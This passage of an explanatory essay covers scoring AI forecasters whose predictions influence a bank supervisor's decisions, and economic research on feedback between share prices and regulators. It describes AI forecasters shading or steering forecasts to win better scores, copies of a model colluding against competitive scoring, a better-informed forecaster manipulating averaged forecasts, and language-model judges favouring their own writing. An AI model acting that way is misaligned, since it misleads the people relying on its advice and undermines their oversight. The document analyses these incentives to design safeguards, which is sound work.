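Large weights make scores very noisy. With the 5% lottery, in about one decision in 200 a bank gets no loan but its depositors still get their money back. Each such case gives an honest forecaster a loss of 16.2, about 49 times its average loss. Suppose the honest forecaster reports a 10% chance that depositors get their money back without the loan, and a rival reports 20%. The supervisor would need about 3,000 independent decisions before the expected gap between their scores reached twice its standard error. It would have to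 deny about 150 loans by lottery, and depositors at about 74 more banks would lose money as a result.

The forecaster must also find the lottery credible. Chen and colleagues show that the supervisor doesn't need to fix the odds in advance, but the forecaster must believe that every action has some chance of being taken. Few forecasters would expect a supervisor to withhold a loan that the supervisor believed would raise depositors' chances sixfold.

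### Paying the forecaster for a good outcome

If the operator can say which outcome is good, a small change to the Brier loss removes the forecaster's motive to steer the supervisor away from the loan in the bank example. The operator gives the forecaster a bonus of 1 whenever depositors get their money back and subtracts the Brier loss as usual. If the true chance of repayment under the chosen action is q, an honest forecaster expects a score of q − q(1 − q) = q². That is 0.36 with the loan and 0.01 without it. The forecaster now does best by steering the supervisor towards the loan, and a false probability for the loan still lowers its expected score.

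In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret scores of this kind as selling the forecaster shares in the decision maker's project. The forecaster recommends an action, the decision maker takes it, and each share pays out in proportion to how well the project goes. In the bank example, each share pays 1 if depositors get their money back. The price starts at zero and rises as the forecaster buys more. A forecaster that expects a 60% chance of repayment keeps buying until the next share costs 0.60, so the number it buys reveals its forecast. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best action.

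They prove that such a score can reveal only the recommended action's average value. Suppose depositors might get back all of their money, half or none, and the supervisor values these outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. Everyone getting half for certain has the same average value as an even chance of all or nothing. A score that also rewarded the forecaster for saying which of these it expects could not guarantee the right recommendation for every possible belief, because it would sometimes favour a worse action whose outcome is easier to predict.

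Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij avoid this limit by assuming that the average values of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The score can then be the value of the outcome plus Δ times an ordinary accuracy score between 0 and 1. The accuracy part adds at most Δ, so it can't make up for recommending a worse action, but it still rewards a full and honest forecast for the action taken.

However, the operator has to know Δ. Suppose it sets Δ at 0.4, but making the loan is only 0.05 better than withholding it once its cost to taxpayers is counted. If accuracy is measured as one minus the Brier loss, a forecaster that steers away from the loan gains 0.4 × (0.91 − 0.76) = 0.06 for accuracy and loses 0.05 in value. So it steers away from the loan, in the kind of close decision where a supervisor most wants advice.

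A more basic weakness of outcome-based pay is that somebody must put a value on everything that matters. If the bonus depends only on whether depositors get their money back, the forecaster will recommend a loan that raises their chance from 58% to 60%, no matter how much it costs taxpayers. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how it reports the result. Outcome-based pay also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which is dangerous if the forecaster can affect the bank in ways other than giving advice. And it breaks the rule behind consequence-invariant training, because it rewards the forecaster directly for the effects of its advice.

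Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the supervisor consults several forecasters, the score generally can't let any of them profit from a failure, so they can't sell shares short. A general-purpose score of this kind also can't pay forecasters according to how much they changed the supervisor's mind, so a forecaster with no useful information may earn as much as one whose evidence changed the decision. They suggest basing pay on how useful each forecaster's information was expected to be before anyone saw it.

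### Removing the reward for predictability

The Brier loss rewards steering because of its uncertainty term, q(1 − q). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij propose estimating that term and subtracting it, which leaves only the penalty for inaccuracy, (p − q)².

The operator can't estimate the uncertainty from a single bank, but it can from a group of similar ones. Suppose n banks received the same forecast p and the same action, and a share r of them repaid their depositors. The operator then gives the forecaster a loss of

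(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error in the forecast. If the supervisor makes loans to ten banks with a forecast of 60% and six repay, the loss is −0.027. The loss can be negative because it is an estimate, and it would average zero over many such groups. Two banks per group are enough to remove the bias, but the loss is then very noisy.

This method also works for a single published forecast, as long as an accurate one exists. In the newspaper example, the Brier loss rewarded announcing a 100% chance of a bank run. If the newspaper published the same forecast in many similar towns, only the three self-consistent forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) would get the best expected corrected score. The forecaster could still influence whether a run happens by choosing among them.

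For the loan decision, the correction removes the reward for lying without rewarding honesty. A forecaster that honestly reports 60% and 10% expects a corrected loss of zero on the banks that get loans. If it instead reports 5% for the loan, it also expects a corrected loss of zero on the banks that don't get loans. Any small outside reason to prefer one action would therefore be enough to determine which forecast it reports.

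The formula also assumes that outcomes in a group are independent, but banks often fail together. If every bank in a group always had the same result, r would be either 0 or 1, so the formula would subtract nothing and the score would be the ordinary Brier loss.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each one by its rival's loss minus its own. The supervisor can then avoid both lotteries and payments for outcomes. If the forecasters persuade it to take a more predictable action, both losses fall by the same amount, so neither score changes.

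The supervisor also needs a rule for combining the two forecasts for each action. In Hudson's main version, it uses the more favourable one, then takes the action that looks best. The table shows the expected results for the weak bank. Except where stated, the forecasters report the true chances of 60% with the loan and 10% without it.

| What the forecasters report | Supervisor's decision | A's result | B's result |
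|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Loan | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 5% with the loan | Loan | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Both report 5% with the loan | No loan | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 90% without the loan | No loan | −0.64 | +0.64 |

If A alone understates the benefit of the loan, B's honest forecast still leads the supervisor to make it, and A's error lowers its score. If both understate it, either one can gain 0.30 by switching to the truth. So a pair of lies that leads to the wrong decision is unstable, because at least one forecaster can do better by changing its report.

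Hudson proves this in general for two or more forecasters that all know the true probabilities. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no forecaster can improve its own score by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes its preferred action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Honest forecasts for every action are always an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that the only symmetric scores that can achieve this result are built on this kind of competition, so operators are unlikely to choose one by accident.

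The forecasters have to compete over the difference in their scores rather than for a winner's prize. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose stated confidence determines how much they may do without approval, cites work by Witkowski and colleagues showing that winner-take-all prizes encourage exaggeration. For example, if both forecasters believe the chance of an event is 60% and one reports 61%, that forecaster wins 60% of the time instead of tying.

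The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for the action that the supervisor rejects. In the bank example under the Brier loss, both forecasters could report anything from 0% to just under 60% for the bank without the loan, and neither could gain by changing its report. The supervisor would make the right decision but might badly misjudge how much good the loan does. If it needs to know the size of the benefit, for example to justify the cost to parliament, it can sometimes choose at random. Hudson shows that, with two forecasters, the random choice need only include actions the supervisor would be willing to take if it knew the truth, whereas Chen and colleagues' method has to include every action, even a disastrous one.

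A supervisor could also always take an action about which the forecasters disagree. In theory this makes them honest about every action, but how the supervisor treats a bank would then depend on tiny errors in the forecasts.

A supervisor who does not want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the forecasts instead. With two forecasters, this also works if the supervisor's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average far enough to correct the others, but Hudson shows that averaging still works if groups of forecasters can change their reports together.

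A supervisor often has many more than two options. "Support" might mean a loan, a guarantee or a forced sale, and if the forecasters give only one number for all of these, they can influence which one the supervisor chooses. Hudson shows that the supervisor can repeatedly split the options in half and compare the halves, so choosing among 64 detailed plans takes only six comparisons.

#### Tests on a small network

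Hudson tested the method on the small neural network described earlier. In one version of the test, the network competed against an identical copy of itself. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, and trained each to beat the other.

Both versions became more accurate about the chosen action and about all eight actions together. The decisions kept getting better for the simulated decision maker, but with ordinary training they stopped improving early. Each version's differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

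In networks that had already learned to steer, only competition between two different forecasts worked better than training with the decisions held fixed. The identical copies did about as well as that training, which makes sense because identical forecasts tie whichever action the decision maker takes. The results also held when Hudson used the Brier loss instead of the logarithmic score, averaged the forecasts, or added more forecasters.

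These experiments support the method but do not test the theorem directly. The simulated decision maker chose partly at random, favouring actions with better forecasts, so every action had some chance of being taken. All the forecasts came from the same small network, which could not reason about its rival as a language model can.

### When both forecasters are AI systems

Two AI forecasters can't both gain from colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. But copies of the same model might not compete. If both copies report 5% for the loan, each gets zero, the same as if both were honest. The argument for honesty relies on one of them reporting something different to gain 0.30. Copies that always give the same answer never do that, and a model that realised its copy would reason the same way might see no advantage in trying.

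This matters less in training than in use. A developer can hold one forecast fixed while adjusting the model to improve the other, as Hudson did, so the reward for deviating from the other forecast affects training even if the model never reasons about it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on paying language models for advice, lists collusion and correlation between advisers among the problems its design leaves unsolved.

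Competition also can't correct a mistake that both forecasters make. If both believe that the loan gives depositors only a 5% chance, they will both say so, the supervisor will withhold the loan, and nobody will learn that they were wrong. AI forecasters trained on similar data are likely to share some errors, so a supervisor shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Using different models reduces this risk but may leave one forecaster better informed than the other. Suppose both know that the chance is 60% with the loan, but only A knows that it is 10% without it. B wrongly believes it is 70% without the loan. If the supervisor uses the more favourable forecast for each action, it will withhold the loan solely because of B's mistake.

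Averaging would correct B's mistake if A were honest, because the average forecasts would be 60% with the loan and 40% without it. But A would only tie with B. If A instead reports 15% for the loan, the average for the loan falls to 37.5% and the supervisor withholds it. A then beats B by 0.36, and nobody can check A's false forecast because the loan was never made. So a better-informed forecaster can gain by steering the supervisor towards the action about which its rival is most mistaken.

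Giving both forecasters the same files makes this less likely, as does using the same model for both. Hudson considers unequal information less of a concern when both forecasts come from one model, and the experiment with two slightly different forecasts showed no loss of honesty. But using one model makes shared errors more likely. For a supervisor, giving identical files to two models from different companies seems a better compromise, especially if the supervisor sends large disagreements to its examiners instead of settling them by a formula.

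Another problem arises if a language model also decides what the outcome was. A public record can show whether depositors got their money back, but somebody has to judge whether a loan "restored confidence". Della Penna notes that language models tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges. He proposes letting a forecaster's advice influence the decision but not the verdict used to score the forecast, and calculates how much influence on the verdict an operator can tolerate. Under the Brier loss, a ten-point misreport raises the forecaster's expected loss by 0.01. His bound then guarantees honesty only if the forecaster's report shifts the chance of any verdict by less than half a percentage point.

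### Letting forecasters choose what to forecast

So far the supervisor has chosen which outcomes to ask about. If it asks only about depositors, it may never learn that the loan would probably start a run at another bank. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the competition so that forecasters choose which outcomes to distinguish.

They give the example of a company deciding whether to replace an old software system:

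| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with the old system | Chance with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

When all four outcomes are listed, the old system is slightly better, with an average value of 7.60 against 7.45. Combining the two successful outcomes into one doesn't change the decision. But if the forecaster also combines the two kinds of failure, and the company assumes each kind is equally likely, the new system appears better by 7.75 to 7.40. The company would then install the new system, which has a 20% chance of a major failure.

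No scoring rule can reliably give a single forecaster an incentive to submit the simplest list that leaves out nothing important. The shortest list is sometimes the right one, so it must be able to get the top score. A forecaster can then always submit the shortest list, and the company can't tell what is missing.

In the solution by Hudson and colleagues, one forecaster proposes a list of categories, which another may split further. The scores reward simplicity, but if the second forecaster's changes would alter the decision, the second takes four points from the first, which is more than the first could gain through simplicity. The first forecaster therefore does best by proposing the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision. In another version, the first forecaster can reply with still more detail, and avoids the penalty if this reverses the decision again.

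One AI system can play both roles if it keeps no memory between turns. It sees only the latest list each time, and the scores give it no incentive to make its next turn easier. Hudson and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. In one, models chose a few pixels of a handwritten digit to show a judge, which had to identify the digit. In the other, language models chose a small set of software tests to help a weaker model tell which of two programs was better. The supervisor's problem is harder because nobody can check afterwards what would have happened to the bank without the loan.

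### What works in training and in live use

A developer with a good simulator may not need any of these remedies. It can run the same simulated bank twice, once with the loan and once without, and score both forecasts, so the forecaster can't keep a dishonest forecast from being tested by influencing the decision. Training on past decisions also removes the incentive to steer the decision, although misleading records remain a problem.

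Joint scoring is most useful in training when each case allows only one action, for example when the simulator takes a lot of computing to run or the model is learning from real but low-stakes decisions. It needs only a second forecast, and the developer doesn't have to put a value on every outcome. A developer strictly following the rule for consequence-invariant training would still not use joint scoring on the results of published forecasts. Random choice with reweighting also works in a simulator, where a bad decision harms nobody and the developer can run enough cases to average out the noise. The corrected Brier loss suits simulation too, because the developer can repeat the same case with independent outcomes.

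In live use, a score affects an AI forecaster only if somebody retrains or selects it based on the results, or if the model tries to score well. A supervisor is therefore more likely to use these methods to choose between vendors. It could give two vendors the same files, ask both about every action, and keep a running total of the difference in their losses. If one vendor always reported 5% for loans with a 60% chance of success, the expected total would reach twice its standard error after about 13 loans. If the vendor reported 50% instead, this would take about 380 loans.

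A supervisor that makes five such loans a year could catch the first vendor in under three years, but would need about 76 years to catch the second. Lotteries would speed up the comparison only by putting more depositors at risk, so the supervisor should use them only for choices in which it has no strong preference, such as which of two similar banks to inspect first. Paying vendors for good outcomes is reasonable only if the supervisor can put a fair price on those outcomes and the vendor can influence them only through its advice.

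## Deciding how far to rely on the forecast, with evidence from asset prices

A supervisor that has chosen its question and its score still has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Managers, takeover bidders and regulators have long faced the same decision with share prices. A share price is a forecast of what a company will be worth, made by people who lose money if they are wrong. Managers, bidders and regulators can change the company's value by acting on the price, and economists call this influence of price on value a *feedback effect*.

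### How much prices influence decisions

Companies sometimes drop a merger after seeing how investors react to the announcement. Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, found that this reaction predicts whether the companies complete the deal. Luo also found that neither traders' guesses about which deals would collapse nor their view of the deal's quality could explain the pattern. The link was stronger when the companies could cancel easily and when traders probably knew something the companies didn't. It also grew stronger after companies adopted international accounting standards, according to *Do Improvements in the Information Environment Enhance Insiders' Ability to Learn from Outsiders?* (2015).

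Investment follows share prices too. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2007), in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, studied 7,268 companies from 1981 to 2001 to see whether managers follow the price more closely when it contains information they lack. Because that information can't be observed directly, the researchers used two indirect measures. The first was how far a company's shares move independently of the market and the industry, and the second was an estimate of how often informed traders are active, based on imbalances between buy and sell orders.

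For a company at the 25th percentile on the first measure of private information, an increase of 1 in the ratio of market value to book value was associated with extra investment worth 3.1% of the company's assets. At the 75th percentile, the response was 19% larger. The same comparison on the second measure gave a difference of 21%. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang acknowledge that both measures could reflect something other than private information.

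They also found that investment followed the price less closely at companies that many financial analysts covered. Analysts got much of their information from managers, so their reports moved the price without adding much that managers didn't know. An AI forecaster that worked mainly from a supervisor's own published reports would have the same weakness, and could be accurate without giving the supervisor any reason to change its mind.

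Takeovers are harder to study. A low share price may attract bidders, but the price rises when traders expect a bid, which hides the connection. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, therefore looked for price falls that had nothing to do with the company. When investors pull their money out of a mutual fund, the fund has to sell some of what it holds. The researchers calculated how much of each company's stock would be sold if every fund that lost at least 5% of its assets to withdrawals cut all its holdings in proportion.

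Edmans and colleagues studied 6,555 takeover bids between 1980 and 2007, measuring how far each company's value fell short of what similar companies achieved. After correcting for anticipated bids and similar distortions, they estimated that an increase in the shortfall from the 25th to the 75th percentile raised the chance of a bid in the following year by seven percentage points. The average chance was about 6%. Without the correction, the estimated increase was one point.

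Decision makers may also follow price movements that mean nothing. *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2019) used similar fund sales to isolate meaningless falls in the share prices of a company's competitors. After a typical fall (one standard deviation), American companies invested 4.3% less than their average. The researchers estimated the total reduction in investment at about $29 billion a year from 1996 to 2011. In companies with several divisions, head office cut the budget of the division whose competitors' shares had fallen. The effect was larger where managers had less precise information of their own.

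The size of these last two effects is in doubt. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, shows that the standard measure of fund sales accidentally includes the share's actual return in the same quarter, so it may pick up real bad news about the company. Once Wardlaw removed the return, fund outflows hardly moved prices, and many published results disappeared. Berger (2019) concludes that selection bias explains the apparent effect of fund sales on investment and share issues. In a preliminary paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Wang adds that companies respond to such shocks by issuing shares, which changes their real prospects as well as their price.

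The studies of mergers and investment do not depend on fund sales. They support the more modest conclusion that managers pay attention to prices, and pay more attention when prices contain information the managers don't already have.

Bank supervisors also use prices. *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2006) cites a survey in which Federal Reserve supervisors said they often used market data to assess banks. The US deposit insurer uses such data to choose which banks to examine more closely. American governments spent nearly $3 billion examining banks and similar institutions directly in 2005, whereas using market prices costs almost nothing. It is tempting to rely on a forecast that costs a few dollars for the same reason.

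### How acting on a price can remove the information in it

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) explains why prices may stop revealing what a regulator needs to know when the regulator relies on them. Suppose a bank's shares are worth x if the regulator leaves it alone. A rescue adds 20 to that value but requires money and effort from the regulator, who therefore wants to rescue the bank only when x is below 50. Traders know x and what the regulator wants to do.

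| Value if left alone | What the supervisor wants to do | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Rescue | 45 |
| 45 | Rescue | 65 |
| 65 | Nothing | 65 |
| 75 | Nothing | 75 |

A price of 65 fits both a weak bank that traders expect the supervisor to rescue and a healthier one that they expect it to leave alone. Every price between 50 and 70 is ambiguous in this way, and the two possible values are always 20 apart.

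The price leaves two possible values for the bank, 45 and 65. The supervisor can tell which is right if it has its own estimate that is always off by less than 10, because the estimate will be below 55 if the bank is worth 45 and above 55 if it is worth 65. If the estimate can be off by 12, a reading of 55 fits either value, and the supervisor can't follow the rule it wants to.

With no estimate at all, no price can be right. If two banks of different value had the same price, the supervisor would have to treat them the same way, and their shares would be worth different amounts. So each value would need its own price. But the supervisor could then infer each bank's value from its price and would rescue every bank worth less than 50, which produces the duplicate prices in the table. Bond and colleagues suggest that in a real market trading would break down, with dealers refusing to quote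 prices for some banks because they would lose money.

The exact limit of 10 holds only if the supervisor's errors never exceed a fixed size. Real examiners occasionally make large errors, so they could reduce the ambiguity without eliminating it.

The problem arises only when the action raises the price. If the supervisor instead closed weak banks and sold their assets cheaply, costing shareholders 20, a bank worth 45 would trade at 25 and one worth 65 would trade at 65. Banks of different value would always trade at different prices, so the supervisor could act on prices alone.

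Bond and colleagues cite some evidence that rescues make prices less informative. When examiners gave a weak bank an unexpectedly bad rating, the price of its debt rose, presumably because investors expected the supervisor to intervene. Debt prices also reflected risk less closely where governments were more likely to support a bank's creditors.

An AI's forecast can be ambiguous in the same way. The AI may give a 5% chance of failure to a sound bank, or to a weak one that it expects the supervisor to rescue. A supervisor that took the 5% to mean the bank was sound might then let a weak bank fail.

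But a supervisor can ask an AI how likely the bank is to fail without a rescue, which it can't do with a share price. An honest and accurate answer removes the ambiguity even if the supervisor has no estimate of its own. This is the greatest advantage an AI forecaster has over a market, but it depends on conditional forecasts, and the supervisor can check only the forecast for the action it takes.

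### Keeping an independent estimate

Bond and colleagues mainly advise regulators to keep doing their own bank examinations. In their model, regulators need these examinations to interpret the price, even though traders know everything about the bank. Dessaint and colleagues' finding is consistent with this advice, since managers with good information of their own were less easily misled by noise in prices.

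A supervisor whose AI answers conditional questions needs its examiners for a different reason, to catch the AI's mistakes. If a bank's shares are too expensive, anyone who knows it can profit by selling them, and the sales push the price down. Nobody makes money by correcting an AI's private forecast, so an error can persist until enough banks have failed or survived to reveal it. That could take decades for a supervisor with 40 banks. A second AI may not catch the error, because it may make the same mistake.

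The examiners' estimate is a useful check only if they reach it independently, so they should write it down before anybody reads the forecast. If the supervisor gives the AI the examiners' files, as it should when asking about a rescue, it can include their evidence but leave out their conclusion. Otherwise the AI may repeat the examiners' view, and the supervisor will mistake this for independent agreement.

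Bayes' rule gives a starting point for combining the estimates. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each estimate gets a weight proportional to one divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose the supervisor can guess a bank's value to within about 20 from its size and type, the examiners to within 10 and the forecaster to within 5. The weights are then 5%, 19% and 76%.

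These weights would be wrong if the AI and the examiners relied on the same misleading accounts. Their errors would then be similar, and the supervisor would be too confident in the result. The supervisor can partly check for this by seeing whether the AI and the examiners were wrong about the same banks in the past.

### Choosing which security to watch

In Bond and colleagues' model, a supervisor whose estimate is only just good enough may still make the wrong decisions, because traders' expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose traders think the supervisor might rescue a bank worth slightly more than 50. They pay more for its shares, and its share price then matches that of a weaker bank with a fairly similar value. The supervisor can't always use its estimate to tell the two apart, so it sometimes rescues the stronger bank, as traders expected.

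The type of mistake depends on which security the supervisor watches. A share can't be worth less than nothing, so its value changes little when a bank is nearly bankrupt and much more when the bank is healthy. A supervisor that watches the share price may therefore rescue too many banks. Fixed-payment debt follows the opposite pattern over much of its range, because its holders gain nothing more once full repayment is certain. Watching its price can lead to too few rescues. If both securities trade freely and the supervisor watches both, the right decisions are the only possible outcome. But this doesn't help a supervisor whose own estimate is too poor.

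A prediction market can help even then. Suppose traders can also buy a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor rescues the bank and nothing otherwise. If the shares trade at 65 and the contract at 1, the bank must be worth 45 without a rescue. If the shares trade at 65 and the contract at zero, the bank must be worth 65 without one. Bond and colleagues prove that this works however little the supervisor knows, provided everyone can see and verify whether a rescue took place.

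A supervisor could copy the method by asking an AI how likely the bank is to fail and how likely it is to be rescued. A 5% chance of failure together with a near-certain rescue would be a warning. Asking for the risk of failure under each possible action is simpler and directly gives the supervisor the information it needs. It also avoids the danger that an undecided supervisor will take a 90% chance of rescue as a recommendation.

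### Committing to rely less on the forecast

The model so far assumes that traders always put what they know into the price. In *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2015) drop this assumption and find that a government can sometimes do better by promising to rely less on the market. Their reasoning is about how much risk traders are willing to take.

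Suppose a supervisor uses its own, very accurate information to offset half of any shortfall in a bank's value. A trader who has discovered a problem at the bank can then expect to gain only half as much from selling the bank's shares. But the uncertainty about the bank's final value also halves, so the variance of that value, the usual measure of risk, falls to a quarter of what it was. In the model, a trader's position is proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance, so the trader sells twice as many shares and the price reflects more of what the trader knows.

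Now suppose the supervisor offsets half of the shortfall implied by the share price. Traders can already see the price, so they learn nothing new about the bank from the offset and remain just as uncertain. They trade as cautiously as they would if the supervisor did nothing. The price contains less information when the supervisor relies on it more.

In a 2011 version of the paper, Bond and Goldstein show that a government making moderate corrections of this kind should commit to giving the price less weight than Bayes' rule recommends. In the earlier example, it would give the examiners' information a weight of more than 19%. This commitment is hard to keep, because once the government knows the price, it would do better to use it fully. One solution is to appoint an official who is overconfident about his own information. The conclusion reverses for actions that make weak banks weaker,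 such as closing them. Relying on prices then encourages informed trading, and a government may do better to commit to a rule based on the market.

Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017), in *Selloffs, bailouts, and feedback*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. For example, a trader who knows that a bank trading at 50 is really worth 30 would normally earn 20 a share by borrowing shares and selling them. If the sale prompts a rescue that restores the bank's value to 50, the trader earns nothing and so has no reason to sell. If the supervisor has committed to ignoring one such sale in four, the trader expects to earn 5 a share and may sell.

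Boleslavsky and colleagues prove that an authority can make some people better off and nobody worse off by committing to intervene less often than it otherwise would when the market provides the strongest evidence for intervening, and more often when the market provides evidence against it. The authority can do this by delegating the decision to somebody with a known bias.

Some evidence suggests that traders' research depends on what they expect companies to do. In a study of merger announcements, Barbopoulos and a co-author found that when investors welcomed a deal, the buyer's share price often became more informative afterwards if it had contained little information before. The researchers attribute this to the deal being more likely to go through.

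This kind of restraint would make bank failures much more likely. If a supervisor ignored one in four warnings about banks with a 40% risk of failure, the average risk among those banks would be 13.75%, instead of 5% if it acted on every warning. Restraint would also bring much less benefit with an AI forecaster than with traders, because the AI does not need a trading profit to do its research and can investigate a bank just as thoroughly when a rescue is certain.

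The problem may come back indirectly because AI forecasters read share prices, betting markets and financial news. If traders know that the supervisor acts on the AI's forecast, and that the forecast follows the share price, they have the same reason to keep their information to themselves. A supervisor can test how much this matters by running the forecaster twice on each bank, once with market prices and once without. If the two forecasts differ a lot, the supervisor is still relying heavily on the market.

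Another reason to limit reliance on an AI is that doing so weakens its incentive to shade its forecasts. In the earlier example, the chance of a rescue equalled the forecast, and the best-scoring report overstated the risk by 5.7 percentage points. Suppose the chance of a rescue is instead the average of the forecast and an examiners' estimate of 30%. The best-scoring report is then 32.2% and the true risk 29.1%, an error of 3.1 points. Averaging is worth doing if the examiners are nearly as accurate as the AI, but if they are much less accurate, their mistakes could easily do more harm than the shading. A supervisor has less reason to average in the examiners' estimate if the forecaster learned only from past questions.

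#### Following a fixed rule

Bond and colleagues show that publishing a rule that depends only on the share price can restore a consistent price but can't produce the decisions the supervisor wants. To make those decisions from the price alone, the supervisor would need banks of different value to have different prices, but the rule in the table gives some of them the same price.

For example, the supervisor could promise a rescue at any price up to 55 and none at 65 or more, with the probability falling steadily in between. A bank worth 50 would then trade at 60 and have a 50% chance of a rescue. Each value between 35 and 65 would produce a different price, but a bank worth 40 would go without a rescue one time in six, and a bank worth 60 would get an unnecessary rescue just as often. Bond and colleagues prove that any rule of this type departs from the supervisor's preferred decisions over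 a range of values at least as wide as the effect of a rescue, which is 20 in this example.

If the forecaster is an AI, the supervisor can ask it to predict the risk if there were no rescue, and apply a sharp threshold to that prediction. This risk is the same whether or not a rescue follows, but the AI may still have an incentive to misreport it.

### Deciding what to disclose

The two models have conflicting implications for openness. In the earlier one, a supervisor that publishes its own estimate before trading starts removes the self-fulfilling mistakes, because traders can then work out what it will do. This doesn't help if the estimate is too inaccurate. Bond and colleagues also warn that banks may give examiners less access if they know the results will become public, which would make the estimate less accurate.

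Bond and Goldstein find that publishing the supervisor's estimate makes prices less informative. Traders profit from knowing more about a bank than others do, and the announcement removes part of that advantage. Publishing the supervisor's goals makes prices more informative, because it removes a source of risk without revealing anything about the bank, so traders trade more aggressively on what they know.

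The models give different results because the earlier one assumes that prices already reflect everything traders know. When traders have to be persuaded to reveal what they know, the argument for keeping the estimate private is stronger.

An AI forecaster has no trading advantage to protect, so the supervisor can give it confidential findings without reducing its effort. The supervisor should do this privately, because publishing the findings might start a run. Telling the forecaster how the supervisor will react helps an honest one predict the outcome, and it can remove the bias that Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu describe in forecasts of quantities. But if the forecaster is trying to improve its score on a yes-or-no question, it can use the same information to work out how far to shade its forecast. The supervisor doesn't have to decide whether to announce its goals if it asks for the risk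 under each action, because the forecaster can answer without knowing which action the supervisor will prefer.

### Central banks that follow private forecasts

Central banks face a version of the same problem when they use other people's inflation forecasts to set interest rates. According to Bond and colleagues, Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford observed in 1997 that if policy depends on such forecasts, there may be no set of forecasts consistent with the policy.

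In the earlier example, the central bank's target is 2% and inflation will be 5% if the bank does nothing. If private forecasters know both figures and exactly how much of the gap the bank will close, they will forecast the inflation that actually occurs. The bank then tries to work backwards from their forecast.

| Share of the gap the central bank closes | Private forecast | Error in the bank's estimate of underlying inflation if the forecast is off by 0.1 points |
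|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.1 points |
| Half | 3.5% | 0.2 points |
| Nine tenths | 2.3% | 1 point |
| All | 2.0% | The bank can't estimate it |

The more successful the policy, the less the bank can learn from the forecasts. If the bank always hit its target, every forecast would be 2% whatever the underlying inflation rate. The bank would then not know how to set interest rates, so it would miss the target and the forecasts would be wrong. If the forecasts did reveal the underlying inflation rate, the bank would offset it completely, and the forecasts would all return to 2%.

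A central bank that asked an AI to predict next year's inflation would have this difficulty. It could avoid it by asking what inflation would be if interest rates stayed where they are, or followed some other stated path. But the AI would still have to learn what happens without a policy response, using a history in which central banks nearly always responded. Similarly, a supervisor that rescues every weak bank has no record of what happens to weak banks that aren't rescued.

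### Bank capital with a price trigger

Some economists have proposed replacing an official's decision with an automatic rule based on a price. A bank would issue *contingent capital*, bonds that turn into shares if the bank's share price falls to a set level. The conversion would reduce the bank's debt just when it was in trouble.

The economists Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang warned that such a trigger may allow more than one correct share price. Suppose a bank has ten shares and one bond on which it owes 10, and the bond converts into shares if the share price is 5 or less. The number of correct share prices depends on how many new shares the bondholder receives.

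| New shares on conversion | Value to be divided between shareholders and bondholder | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Which price is consistent with the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 5.50 | 3.25 | Both |
| 1 | 58 | 4.80 | 5.27 | Neither |
| 2 | 65 | 5.50 | 5.42 | 5.50 only |

In the first row, conversion is bad for shareholders. If traders expect no conversion, the shares trade at 5.50 and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, the shares fall to 3.25 and the bond converts. The bank is equally healthy in both cases, so pessimism alone can trigger conversion. In the second row, conversion is good for shareholders. At 4.80 the bond must convert, but conversion would lift the shares to 5.27, a price at which the bond must not convert.

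The third row avoids both problems, because two shares at the trigger price of 5 are worth exactly what the bank owes on the bond, so neither side gains or loses when it converts. But since shareholders lose nothing from the conversion if the share price falls to the trigger, the bond does little to discourage them from taking risks.

Replacing the share price with an AI's forecast of that price would not help. The forecast would have two self-consistent values in the first row, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, and none in the second, as with the supervisor's sharp threshold. The AI would have to estimate something that conversion can't change, such as the total value to be divided between the shareholders and the bondholder. The contract could then convert the bond if this value falls below 60. The estimate would have one correct value for each bank, and that value would determine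 whether each bond in the table converts.

Such a contract would be hard to enforce. Investors who lost money would argue that the AI's estimate was wrong, and neither side could easily prove its case without a market price for the whole bank. The company that runs the forecaster might also hold the bonds or sell its services to a bondholder.

A less drastic proposal is to let the price trigger an investigation. Bond and Goldstein cite a plan by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales under which the government would have to run a stress test on any bank whose market price fell below a set level. The test would check whether the bank could survive a severe downturn, and the government would step in only if the results showed a need. A false alarm would then take up some examiners' time instead of triggering a rescue.

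This arrangement suits an AI forecaster well. The supervisor could send examiners to any bank whose forecast risk of failing without a rescue was above 10%, and base the rescue decision on what they found. A forecaster that exaggerated the risk would mostly cause unnecessary visits, and each visit would produce evidence that the forecast was wrong. Understating the risk would be more dangerous, because nobody would visit the bank and the mistake might go unnoticed until the bank failed. The supervisor should therefore also examine a few banks chosen at random from those with low forecasts.

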